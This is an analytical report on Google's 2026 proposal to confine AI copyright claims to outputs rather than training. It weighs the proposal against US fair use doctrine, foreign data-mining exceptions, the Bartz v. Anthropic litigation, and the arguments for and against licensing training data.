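# Google's 2026 proposal that copyright should apply to AI outputs and not to AI training

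## Where copyright meets a generative AI model

Copyright gives the author of a book, picture, song or other original work exclusive rights over it, most importantly the right to make copies. Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Companies build them by having them process very large numbers of existing works, many of them under copyright, mostly without asking the owners. Whether the companies should have asked is unsettled. More than 50 lawsuits over the question were under way by December 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025).

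In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed that training on publicly available web data without permission should stay lawful, and that copyright claims should concern outputs that copy a work. This report calls this proposal the output-only rule. "Input" means the material a developer copies and processes to build a model, and "output" means what the model produces for a user.

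To judge the rule, it helps to know how often a developer copies a work before any output exists. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that most users see only the generation step. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) counts eight stages in all, starting with the writing of the original work. Five points in this process matter for copyright: storage, training, the finished model, later retrieval, and the answer.

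### What a copyright owner has to prove

American law gives the copyright owner the rights to reproduce a work, to adapt it into "derivative works" such as translations and abridgements, to distribute copies, and to perform or display it in public. European law adds a right of making available, which covers putting a work online for people to open when they like. American law covers much of the same conduct under distribution, performance and display. All these rights protect expression but not ideas or facts, so anyone may write a new novel on the same premise as an existing one, as long as they don't copy its chapters without permission.

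To win an infringement claim, a copyright owner must show a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, an MIT white paper by Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), divides the second requirement into three: the defendant had access to the work, copied expression from it, and produced something "substantially similar". Intent does not matter. The paper's example is George Harrison, whom a court held liable for a tune he had absorbed unconsciously from an earlier hit.

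### One novel's path

Anthropic copied four novels by Andrea Bartz, including *The Lost Night* and *We Were Never Here*, while building the models behind its chatbot Claude. She and two other authors sued. In its order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in unusual detail how the books moved through the company's systems. At least one of Bartz's books went through every stage the judge described.

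In early 2021 an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and in June of that year downloaded at least five million more from the pirate site Library Genesis. In 2022 the company took another two million from a second pirate library. Later it also bought millions of print books, had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned, and threw away the paper. The company put everything in a central library that it meant to keep forever.

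Each download or scan made a copy and so involved the reproduction right. The U.S. Copyright Office considered this clear in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), and most commenters agreed or did not dispute it. The Office advises Congress, and its reports do not bind courts. Deleting the file afterwards does not undo the infringement. Calling a work "publicly available" may only mean that the file is somewhere on the internet, not that the author agreed to its use. Passing the dataset on to others also involves the distribution right.

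This is the owner's easiest point to argue in law, because the copy is complete and verbatim, but finding out about the copy is harder. Schneider and colleagues note that developers often closely guard the make-up of their training data. In the Bartz case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what had gone into various training sets and then clawed it back.

Anthropic conceded that it copied each book selected for training so many times that even estimating the number would be impractical. Its engineers made a working copy of each book, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a copy in "tokens", which are numbers standing for short runs of characters. A model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. It predicts the next token in a passage, and training adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely next time. The Copyright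 Office illustrates this with a line from *Pride and Prejudice*, where training makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few". Repeating this process across trillions of fragments produces a language model.

Training also involves the reproduction right, but in American law a copy counts only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court counted software that stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to read it, and another refused to count a video stream held for 1.2 seconds at a time. Batches of text in a training run could meet this test or fail it, depending on the hardware and software. The answer may not matter much, because developers make durable copies before the run begins.

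The technical evidence on whether a finished model's weights contain a novel it was trained on is in dispute, but the Copyright Office has a workable legal test: whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the particular work. If a model can produce a passage that the user did not supply, the passage must be in the weights in some form. The Office thinks weights can contain a copy even though they are only numbers, because a JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers. Where the test is met, copying the weights copies the passage, and the weights may also infringe the adaptation right.

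This would reach people who had nothing to do with the training. Some developers publish their weights, and when the Office wrote, users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month. If the weights contained a chapter of the novel, every download would be a new reproduction, and publishing them would look a lot like distribution. The owner would have to prove that the model had retained the text, most obviously by getting it to output the text. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs didn't have to prove retention because the district court assumed, as they claimed, that Claude's models held compressed copies. The order is therefore not evidence of whether the models did.

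A system may also use the novel again after training. Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. Suppose Bartz's publisher posts an opening chapter online. When a user asks about the book, the system finds the page and copies its text into the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply from it. Other systems search a database of documents that the developer copied beforehand. According to the Copyright Office, both methods reproduce the text. The copy may be temporary, although many chat services keep a conversation history that can preserve the retrieved text. The copyright owner has to show that the system copied her page for grounding, which is a separate fact from whether the book was in the training data.

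Finally, an answer that repeats pages of the novel probably infringes the reproduction right, and one that adapts them may infringe the adaptation right. Showing the text to users might also count as public display. Disputes over answers are mostly about whether they are substantially similar to the original work. This is easy to decide when the text is verbatim, but harder for a summary or a story blended from many sources, where a court may first exclude any shared material that copyright doesn't protect. The parties may also dispute who did the copying, since a user typed the request. Most plaintiffs in the training cases therefore add a claim of contributory infringement, which would make the developer liable for its users' infringement.

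In Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. The case concerned only copies that Claude's users would not see.

### Fair use and fixed exceptions

Proving all this gets the owner only to what lawyers call a prima facie case, one that succeeds unless the defendant has an excuse. For AI developers in the United States the main excuse is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The developer has the burden of proving it, and the court weighs four factors together:

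1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, does better. Developers say that extracting patterns of language is a different purpose from entertaining a reader; owners reply that a commercial model can turn out entertainment too.
2. The nature of the work. Creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing, which helps a novelist.
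3. How much the defendant took. Training normally takes the entire book, so the dispute is over whether the developer needed all of it and how much of it reaches the public.
4. The effect on the market for the work. Lost sales count. Whether lost fees for training licences count, or a flood of competing AI-written novels that copy nothing, is in dispute.

A court must apply the fair use factors to each use separately, so it can reach different conclusions about different uses of the same book. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the district court held that training on Bartz's novels was fair use but that keeping pirated copies of them in a permanent library was not.

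Many other countries handle at least part of the problem with a text-and-data-mining exception, a statutory rule that permits copying for computer analysis under stated conditions. The legislature weighs the competing interests in advance, so a developer who meets the conditions may copy without waiting for a judge to weigh them. Failing any condition rules out the exception, however worthwhile the project.

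Copyright Office passages reprinted by the California committees show that the conditions vary considerably. The European Union's general exception is open to anyone for any purpose, provided the copier had lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Singapore also requires lawful access, and limits the copies to computational analysis. The United Kingdom's exception covers only non-commercial research. Japan permits analysis only if nobody's purpose is to "enjoy" the work, as in reading a novel for its own sake. A copy of Bartz's novel from a pirate library would presumably fail the lawful-access condition in the EU and Singapore, regardless of how the developer then used it.

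The contrast with fair use is real but incomplete. Japan's exception does not apply where the copying would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner, and a judge applying that test has to consider a question very similar to the fourth fair use factor. In Europe, how the mining exceptions apply to generative AI remains controversial.

### Robots.txt and takedown notices

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, which pages to leave alone. It works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Google-Extended is a robots.txt setting that site operators use to tell Google not to use their pages for certain AI models. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* says that thousands of web publishers use it or similar settings from other companies. Only a site's operator controls its robots.txt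 file, so Bartz could not have used one to keep her novel out of a collection that someone downloaded from pirates.

Notice and takedown deals with copies already in circulation. A rights holder who finds infringing material on an online service sends a notice identifying it, and the service removes it. American law encourages this by shielding services that host other people's uploads from damages if they act promptly on such notices and meet other conditions. Rights holders still have to find the copies themselves.

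### Where the output-only rule would let copyright apply

Under the output-only rule, Bartz would have no claim over the stored file or the training copies, provided the file counted as "publicly available web data". That condition matters for her because neither a pirated ebook nor a scanned paperback obviously fits the phrase. Google says elsewhere that developers should acquire content lawfully and take reasonable steps not to circumvent paywalls, which suggests that it does not mean to defend every source. Websites could still use robots.txt to opt out, but respecting the opt-out would only be good practice for developers, and owners could not enforce it through copyright.

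Google's proposal, read naturally, would also exempt a model's weights from copyright claims. Google wants the test to be whether "a specific image or piece of text" copies a work, and a file of numbers is neither. If a model had memorised a chapter, its author could not sue until the model produced it for someone. Google discusses grounding as a matter for partnerships with websites, and its copyright page does not say whether the fetched copy needs permission. Copyright would apply in full to the model's answers, with filters to stop straightforward reproduction and takedown notices for what gets past them.

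Google has also described copyright as having "always focused on outputs, not inputs". That is hard to reconcile with the American statute, under which the reproduction right covers even copies that nobody reads, so developers need fair use to excuse them. The output-only rule would settle the question in developers' favour instead of leaving it to be decided case by case. A plaintiff in Bartz's position, with no infringing output to point to, could at most complain about the pirated files.

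## What Google's paper says

Google makes the proposal on one page of a 21-page paper about AI regulation in general. The paper is dated June 2026, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google wrote the paper for American federal policymakers. Copyright is one of six subjects in its second half, alongside jobs, children, energy, watermarking and privacy.

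### A regulator for frontier models, existing law for everyday AI

Google divides AI into two tiers. Frontier models are the most advanced ones, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Google wants a new "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, for these models. AI companies would fund it and sit on its board beside independent directors, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google based the idea partly on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year, and their reports would stay confidential.

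Under Google's proposal, widely deployed AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, would not have its own regulator. Google wants the government to rely on existing laws, amending some of them, and to "address outputs, not inputs", by which it means preventing specific harms instead of "micromanaging the science".

Google makes exceptions to this principle for frontier AI. It accepts rules on testing, on the security of model weights and on planning for incidents, all of which concern what a company does before any user sees an output. It would also accept the amount of computing used in training as a temporary test of which companies must join the FARO. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Walker said the line between the tiers should eventually depend on a model's capabilities (Frazier and Walker, 2026). The same model could easily fall on both sides of that line, since a frontier system can also run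 an everyday chatbot.

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to the division because it settles in advance which harms deserve a new institution. His example is a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising to AI summaries, none of which clearly copies one article. Those summaries would pass a copyright test confined to outputs. Google could fairly reply that copyright has never guaranteed anyone an audience and that such a newsroom needs competition law, but it would then be conceding that some of the harm falls outside the test.

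For everyday AI, Google also wants Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated media and to make chatbots carry disclaimers that they are not sentient. It asks for no comparable legal duty on copyright. It says that "responsible" developers should offer opt-outs and that filters "can help".

### The page on copyright

Google calls the use of "publicly available web data" to train models a "transformative, non-expressive use". Non-expressive use means copying a work to extract information from it rather than to present its expression to anyone. Google compares this to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. The comparison leaves out the copies that a developer, unlike the student, makes.

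Google says this use "should remain protected" by fair use in the United States and by text-and-data-mining exceptions abroad. It wants to keep a protection it believes it already has, and is not asking Congress for a new exception. In the next sentence it calls training "legally protected" without qualification. That is Google's legal position rather than settled law, since dozens of lawsuits on the point are still undecided. The word "remain" also doesn't fit every country, since commercial developers in Britain have no such protection.

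Google says that developers should let website owners opt their pages out of model development through robots.txt tags such as Google-Extended. Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on AI and copyright, told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that Google-Extended is "not a copyright control" but a control for web publishers (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The paper refers to copyright exceptions abroad but does not mention that the EU's general exception depends on respecting opt-outs.

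Google says it is paying for "specialized, non-public content" and trying out partnerships with websites whose pages make its AI's answers fresher and more accurate through grounding. These payments are for access and delivery. Carter drew the same distinction for the Communications and Digital Committee, saying that Google doesn't think it needs a licence to train but does take licences for access. Under this distinction, Google would owe nothing for training on a chapter of Andrea Bartz's novel if her publisher posted it free online, while a publisher with a locked archive might have something to sell. The paper gives no programmes, terms or timelines, as Search Engine Journal points out in *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*. Google links to a slightly more detailed statement by Erickson, *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*.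 Erickson counts more than 200 publications in a paid news pilot but does not give the price of any deal.

Google's test for an output is whether it "actually copies an existing work", however someone made it. Google says technical safeguards can help stop a model from reproducing works from its training data. It argues that filters should not try to decide whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work, and would leave those cases to notice and takedown. The page doesn't explain how an owner would learn of a copy that appeared in someone else's private chat, or say whether the user or the developer would be liable for an infringing answer.

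On the page, Google does support one new law, a national standard against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. It has backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress on the subject. This concession does not weaken the output-only rule, because copyright protects works and not faces or voices.

### How the coverage compares with the text

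Press accounts mostly got the outline right but overstated the details. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) takes "publicly available web data" to mean all the art, music and content stored on the internet. Google's phrase is narrower. The paper never defines it, but on its face it excludes private archives and paywalled articles.

Google does not discuss pirated copies on the copyright page. This is a strange omission, because the pirated library was the part of the Bartz case on which the court refused to excuse Anthropic. It is unclear from the page whether Google thinks training on a pirated book that turns up in a web crawl is fair use.

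Google wrote that it is "exploring" new value exchanges with publishers and that AI companies should recognise rights holders' "desires" for them. It didn't accept that publishers whose public pages go into training need to be paid. The trade paper Press Gazette overstated Google's position in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026).

The copyright page proposes no updates to the law except on digital replicas. Walker's announcement could give the impression that Google wants broader reform, because it lists copyright among the areas for "using and updating current laws."

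### The separate filing in July

Google's *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026), registered on 3 July, responds to a European Commission consultation on revising EU copyright law. It covers much of the same ground as the June paper, but Google says more in it about piracy and liability. Its date may explain why people sometimes date the June paper to July.

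Google told the Commission that it filters its crawled training data to remove billions of web addresses that have drawn valid copyright notices. It also said it would welcome policies that help developers exclude large infringing sites from crawled data. Both statements imply that pirated material gets into web crawls. But Google also called it "impossible" for developers to check everything freely available online for infringement, and argued on that basis against new reporting duties.

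Google argued that a user who infringes copyright through a chatbot is responsible, just as the person who photocopies a book is responsible under the law and the maker of the photocopier is not. It said blame should depend on "intent and control", although in American law a person can infringe copyright without intending to. The photocopier comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the user of a photocopier has to supply the book, whereas a chatbot may supply a passage that the user never had.

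If lawmakers accepted both the June and July arguments, developers would face no copyright claims over training on public web data and would have a defence to many claims over outputs. This is much more protection than "focus on outputs" suggests. Google made the liability argument to Brussels and not in its American paper, but Walker made a similar one in August, saying that the law has always drawn a clear line between a tool and how someone chooses to use it.

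### Where the position came from

The June paper mostly combined two arguments that Google had been making for some time, one about how governments should regulate AI and the other about data.

The slogan comes from the argument about regulation. In a blog post summarized in getAbstract's *7 Principles For Getting AI Regulation Right* (2024), Walker recommended that regulation focus on outputs. He sharpened the wording in a speech to a European audience on 1 October 2025, Google's *AI turning ambition into action*, urging regulators to "oversee outputs, not inputs". In that speech, the slogan was about managing the risks of AI without micromanaging science. Varona (2025) reported Walker's appeal to the EU the same day in *Alphabet CLO Urges Europe To Clear Hurdles For AI*.

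Google's argument about data was explicitly about copyright. In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, Walker (2024) described balanced regulation as including fair use and copyright exceptions. Google made the case to the White House in March 2025, in response to a request for ideas for a national AI plan. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* quotes Google as calling fair use and data-mining exceptions "critical" to AI systems' ability to learn from publicly available data. Google also complained that copyright, privacy and patent policies "can impede appropriate access to data", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google and OpenAI seek ending of copyright restrictions for AI training*.

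The submission described the data more plainly than the later paper. MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025), which dates the submission to 13 March, quotes a passage about "copyrighted, publicly available material". By June 2026 the wording was "publicly available web data". The legal claim is much the same, but the newer phrase makes it easier to forget that much of the data is other people's work.

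Google combines the two arguments in the June paper, where it writes that in copyright the focus "should again be on outputs". But in the Brussels speech, "inputs" meant the scientific work that a regulator might interfere with, while in copyright it means novels, photographs and songs that have owners. One can agree that officials shouldn't micromanage research and still think that a company should pay for the books it copies, so the general principle gives the copyright rule very little support.

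Google's preference for existing law also depends on the country. In the United States it wants courts and lawmakers to leave fair use as it understands it, and it told the European Commission that changing the EU's mining exception now would be premature. In Britain it wants new legislation. In response to a government consultation in February 2025, Google (2025) asked for a mining exception for any purpose, with an opt-out for rights holders, and a further exception for commercial research. Carter asked Parliament for a commercial exception again in January 2026. The government officially dropped its plan for such an exception that March, but Complete Music Update reports that Google was still pressing ministers in June, arguing that companies now have to leave Britain to train a model. It is normal for companies to lobby for laws that suit them, but this record is a reason to be a little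 wary when Google appeals to "time-tested rules".

### The Singapore speech and grounding

Walker restated the position on 26 August 2026 at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property in Singapore. Instead of the art student, he used the example of students in a public library who read the books, learn how plot twists work and go home to write their own novels. He warned that a duty to license every piece of publicly available training data "would end AI innovation". He also went further than the paper in one important respect, according to Google's published transcript.

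In June, Google had mentioned grounding only as a subject for partnerships. In Singapore, Walker said Google considers both training and grounding transformative uses, and he asked for "a broad right to train and ground". Website owners would be able to opt out of either.

This claim is harder to defend than the one about training. Google told the European Commission in July that models use training content to learn the characteristics of language, and that this content is often "fungible", meaning that one text will do about as well as another. A grounded system, by contrast, fetches a particular article for its contents. If a user asks what a newspaper found out about a local hospital, the system can't substitute another article of the same length. Google may have a good argument for grounding, but it can't simply reuse the one for training. In November, Reuters' *Setback for Google as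 EU court adviser warns AI chatbot* (2026) reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court thought Gemini, Google's chatbot, may breach copyright rules by using publishers' articles in its answers.

Walker also spoke of a "right" to opt out, which sounds stronger than the June paper's description of opt-outs as good practice. It isn't clear that he meant a right copyright owners could enforce in court. His examples were robots.txt and Google's own controls. Of the three jurisdictions he cited as models (Singapore, Japan and the EU), only the EU makes respecting an opt-out a condition of its copyright exception.

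Google has continued its campaign since. La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026) reported in October that the head of Google France would seek support from members of parliament at a Paris event on 24 November. A bill to make AI firms pay for cultural content was due back in the National Assembly a few days before the event.

### A narrower job for filters

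Google has changed its advice on filters. In an earlier blog post, *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, it wrote that output filters can help restrict "substantially similar" outputs. It expected models themselves to learn to make finer judgements about how similar two works are, what kind of works they are, and whether the new one competes with the old. The post must date from between 2023, when Google launched the Google-Extended control it mentions, and June 2026, when the paper linked to it.

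In the June paper, by contrast, Google says that filters should not "automate subjective decisions" about whether an output is "too similar" to an earlier work. Its other recent statements also give filters a limited role. Erickson writes that filters help prevent models from "exactly replicating" training data, and Walker used nearly the same words in Singapore. In July Google added that lawmakers should not make filtering compulsory.

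The change is reasonable because parodies, quotations and works in a familiar genre all resemble something earlier, and a filter that blocks resemblance would block many lawful ones. Google's stated aim is to protect "open space" for new expression, and a cautious company could easily set such a filter too strictly. The two statements can also be read as consistent, since the blog post said only that filters can help and did not promise that they would catch everything.

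The blog post advised developers to filter outputs "substantially similar" to existing works, which is roughly the American test for infringement. The paper narrows the filters towards exact copies. Suppose a model produces a picture that is very close to a well-known illustration but not identical to it. Under the earlier advice, the developer would try to block the picture. Under the later advice, the picture appears, and the illustrator has to find it and send a notice. This matters more because the output-only rule would also deny her a claim over the copies made for training.

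## The case for leaving training free

Google would save a great deal of money if training stayed free, but some of its allies are critics of big technology companies. *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), opposes broad licensing duties partly because they would give the largest firms a new advantage. Several American legal scholars also think that training is usually lawful. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) advised Congress to pass no new law for now and let the courts decide the cases, whereas Google wants new exceptions in countries such as Britain. Google and its allies make four arguments between them, about what copyright protects, how people learn, what licences would cost and where developers would go.

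### Copying that nobody reads

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Copyright protects the expression in a work, but not its ideas or facts, or the general patterns of language it shares with other works.
2. A developer who trains a model copies works to extract those patterns, and shows the expression to nobody.
3. Copying that only serves to reach what copyright leaves free should not need the owner's permission.
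4. So training should not need permission, although an owner can still sue over an answer that copies her work.

This is the argument from non-expressive use. Hardly anyone disputes its first premise. Its third premise needs legal authority, and supporters rely mainly on two American appeals court decisions, one about video games and one about library books.

Accolade, a games company, wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console. It explored getting a licence but gave up because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Its engineers then bought a console and three Sega cartridges, converted the machine code into a form that programmers can read, and studied the printouts to learn what a cartridge needed to run. They recorded what they learned in a manual, which Accolade used to write its own games. According to its employees, the only Sega code in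 the finished games was a string of about 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least half a million bytes.

To study Sega's programs, Accolade made printouts that no player ever saw. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held for the Ninth Circuit appeals court that this was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected parts of the programs and no other way to get at them. Accolade had copied entire programs, but he gave this very little weight because its ultimate use of them was so limited. He also refused to count ordinary competition against Accolade, which had entered the market with its own games. According to Digital Law Online, another appeals court had used much the same reasoning a little over a month earlier.

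The library case is the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries without asking the authors, and built a search engine on the scans. A user could look up a phrase and find every book that contained it, with up to three "snippets" from each, usually an eighth of a page long. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted.

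The court held that scanning the books for search was transformative because it gave the public information about the books without providing a substitute for them. The authors argued that they could have sold licences for this use. The court replied that authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their own work, and it did not think Google's profit motive changed the result.

EFF argues that training fits "squarely within" fair use precedent because the developer copies works to find statistical relationships, not to republish them. Lee similarly thinks the precedents support treating a new technology as fair use if it does not redistribute significant portions of the works that went into it.

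The precedents do help developers, but they don't match AI training in every respect. Reinhardt's reasoning depended on people being unable to read machine code, whereas anyone can read a novel and take its ideas without copying it. Developers have a good answer, which is that readers can't see the patterns that run through millions of books, just as players couldn't see Sega's technical requirements, and nobody can extract those patterns without making copies.

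Two parts of the Sega ruling are less helpful to the case for free training. Reinhardt counted it in Accolade's favour that the company had not been trying to avoid a fee that others customarily paid. A court might not be able to say the same of an AI developer, because some publishers now sell training data. Reinhardt also gave Sega's programs weaker protection than a traditional literary work would get.

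The Google Books decision has a different limit, because it concerned a search engine, which helps people learn about a book and may lead them to it. A chatbot's answer usually contains no information about the books behind the model, and may replace one of them. The judges were also cautious about displaying text, approving the snippets "at least under present conditions". Courts have been much more willing to excuse scanning that helps readers find a book than scanning that gives them the book itself. Pamela Samuelson (2025), a copyright scholar, contrasts the decision with *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which the court refused to excuse a library that scanned books and lent out the digital copies.

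The second premise is also open to question. A model learns which words tend to follow others, and the choice and order of words are what copyright protects in a novel. In its response to the British government's consultation, Google (2025) said that a model ultimately learns relationships across all the texts together, not those in any individual text. This answers the objection if the model hasn't retained particular passages, but whether it has is a separate dispute.

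Lee, one of the better-known defenders of AI training, supports something narrower than Google's proposal. He told the senators that a model that routinely regurgitates its training material might not be fair use "even in the training", because the developer had not put in sufficient guardrails. On his view, what a model outputs can make its training unlawful, which the output-only rule would not allow.

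### Accolade's losing argument

Walker told his Singapore audience that "traditional copyright has always focused on outputs, not inputs". Accolade made almost the same claim in court, arguing first that copying at an intermediate stage doesn't infringe unless the end product is substantially similar to the original.

In Sega v. Accolade, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that intermediate copying infringes only if the end product does. Judge Reinhardt wrote that the language of the Copyright Act "unambiguously" covers intermediate copying, so any defense of it must rest on one of the Act's exceptions. He also rejected the argument that converting the code was lawful simply because Accolade sought unprotected ideas. Accolade won only on fair use, and Reinhardt called even that question "fairly debatable".

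In the Google Books case, Google needed a fair use defence for scanning books, even though the public could not read the scans on its servers. The court considered separately whether the scanning and the snippets were excusable. It would not have needed to consider the scanning if copyright had always applied only to outputs.

A weaker version of Walker's claim is true. When judges decide whether hidden copying is fair, they care a great deal about what reaches the public. In both cases the defendant won largely because so little of the original reached the public.

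*Sega* and *Google Books* are good precedents for the claim that training is often fair use, but they weigh against the stronger claim that copyright does not apply to training. Only the stronger claim would relieve developers of having to justify their copying, as the output-only rule would.

### Students in libraries and galleries

The art student in Google's paper and the library students in Walker's speech owe nothing to the people whose work they learn from, and few people would want a law that made them owe something. If training is learning in the same sense, developers owe nothing either. Google told the British government that language models learn "in much the same way as people do", and Walker went further in Singapore, calling the two "analytically identical".

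One objection is that the students, unlike a developer, make no copies. A student who scanned the entire library to study at home would also need a legal excuse. Google replies that training involves copying "in a technical sense, but not in a normative sense", because nobody reads or enjoys the copies. More generally, *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls it a trap to believe that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself and that the law should therefore focus on each individual copy, even in the digital world.

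This reply has some force as a view about what the law ought to be, because computers copy whatever they handle. Even opening a web page puts a copy of it on the reader's machine. But the American statute does restrict copying itself, as Accolade's case showed. The reply also makes the comparison with students unnecessary, since a defender who says that the copies don't matter because nobody reads them is repeating the argument about non-expressive use.

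The library example is also weak because libraries normally buy their books. The comparison works badly for pirated novels but better for pages that publishers have put online for anyone to read, which are mostly what Google has in mind.

The other objection concerns scale. Lee's testimony quotes a judge in one of the 2025 cases, who found that a model's consumption of a book "is different than a person's". The judge pointed out that people do not read by guessing words billions or trillions of times. The judge also noted that the developer, Meta, had copied the books to build a tool that can generate a wide range of text, rather than simply giving them to one reader.

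Defenders can reply that copying is often useful because of its scale. A search engine covering three books would be of little use, while Google Books could instantly find what would take a person more than a lifetime to find. EFF similarly argues that the freedom to analyse works still applies when a machine does the analysis.

This reply is reasonable about the reading but doesn't address what happens afterwards. Someone who learns from Andrea Bartz's thrillers becomes, after years of effort, one more thriller writer, while a model that has learned from them can write for millions of people at once. Perhaps the law can leave human learning free because no single student makes much difference to any author's income. If so, the comparison shows that extracting patterns from books isn't wrong, but not that a company should be able to do it on an industrial scale without paying.

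Defenders could drop the comparison between a model's reading and a person's without losing much. The judge who thought the two differ still found the training highly transformative. Lee agrees with that finding and argues from the history of the technology. University researchers discovered that larger and more varied datasets produced better models, and companies later adopted the practice. He thinks this shows that the copying was meant to develop a new technology, which is different from an author's purpose in writing a book.

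### The cost of asking everyone

The practical argument starts from Google's claim that training requires billions of data points. Owners do not have to register a copyright, so nobody has a complete list of who owns what. Each item also adds almost nothing to the finished model, so finding and paying its owner would often cost more than the item was worth. A duty to license everything would therefore either stop training or restrict it to companies rich enough to buy rights in bulk.

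Google calls payment on this scale "prohibitively complex". It doesn't think collecting societies, which license many owners' works together, would solve the problem, because nobody knows the copyright status of most of the material that crawlers collect. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), the legal scholar Matthew Sag also considers licensing impractical for the most advanced models.

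Requiring permission to train AI on copyrighted work would burden universities and hospitals as well as technology companies. *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, says British universities and hospital trusts already have to ask for permission again whenever they share AI training data containing other people's work. It says this is impossible to do quickly or at scale.

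No company could negotiate with the author of every blog post and forum comment on the open web. This is a strong argument against requiring individual negotiation, but a weaker one against requiring payment in general.

Before the courts ruled on Google Books, Google negotiated a settlement under which it would have paid rights holders and used its scans much more extensively. A judge rejected the deal in 2011 as unfair to the authors whom the named plaintiffs were supposed to represent. The episode gives both sides some support. Google was evidently willing to pay for a very large number of works under a single agreement, but the main obstacle was binding all the absent authors to it.

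Google also told the British government that no one type of content, whether news, blogs, recipes or reviews, has "unique value" for training. Books seem to be a counterexample. Lee's testimony cites internal Meta emails in which developers called the pirated book collection Library Genesis "essential" for matching the best models' scores. The court in the Meta case explained that books are high-quality text and help a model work with longer passages. If some kinds of material are worth much more than others, a developer could in principle pay for those and not for less valuable material such as forum comments.

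Google's position also has some internal tension. If no single work is necessary, developers should lose very little by leaving out the works of owners who refuse. The loss would become serious only if a large share of owners refused or asked for high prices, and Google does not show how many would.

EFF's worry about concentration is more persuasive. A company with billions to spend can buy rights to whole archives that a university laboratory or an open-source project could not afford. A licensing duty could easily protect the incumbents that its supporters most want to restrain. Even with free data, though, smaller developers would be at a disadvantage, because the largest models also need what Google calls "enormous compute power". Lawmakers mainly worried about small developers could also exempt them without exempting Google.

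### Training somewhere else

The competition argument has two premises and a double conclusion:

1. A developer can train its models in whichever country has the most favourable law.
2. People in other countries can then use the finished models.
3. So a country that insists on permission will lose investment, and its authors will gain little in return.

Sag applies this to the United States, arguing that if the law turned against AI developers, they could train abroad and either keep the model on a foreign server or bring it home afterwards. Google makes the same argument in Britain. Its head of public policy, Katie O'Donovan, has said that losing training to other countries "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the AI economy, Complete Music Update reported. Lee told the senators that courts and lawmakers should be cautious because China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030.

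The claim that authors would gain little is addressed to people who don't care about data centres. It depends on Sag's view that bringing a finished model home would be lawful because a model is neither a copy of its training data nor a derivative work. If he is wrong about some models, importing them could infringe copyright, and moving the training abroad would not avoid the law. A country might also apply its own conditions to any model that companies sell there, wherever they trained it.

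Complete Music Update replies that this argument fails if other countries also require permission, because developers would have no more lenient country to move to. It concedes that this is "a very big 'if' indeed", and the trend seems to be in the other direction. Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, find that countries with different legal traditions are converging on rules that permit training without express authorisation in some circumstances. They call this a "race to the middle". Such rules would still be more restrictive than Google's proposal, since developers would need permission in other circumstances.

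The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* supports one part of the argument, which is that a single government has limited power over the market in licences. It expects that market to grow in Britain if the law stays as it is, but says that this will depend heavily on copyright rules elsewhere.

A country that restricts training alone risks losing developers to other countries. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify free training everywhere, because if every country had the same rule, none would lose developers to the others. The risk is a problem of coordination between governments and has no bearing on which rule they should choose. Lobbyists can use this argument in London by pointing to America and in Washington by pointing to China, and it would count against almost any national rule that costs companies money.

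### The studies Google paid for

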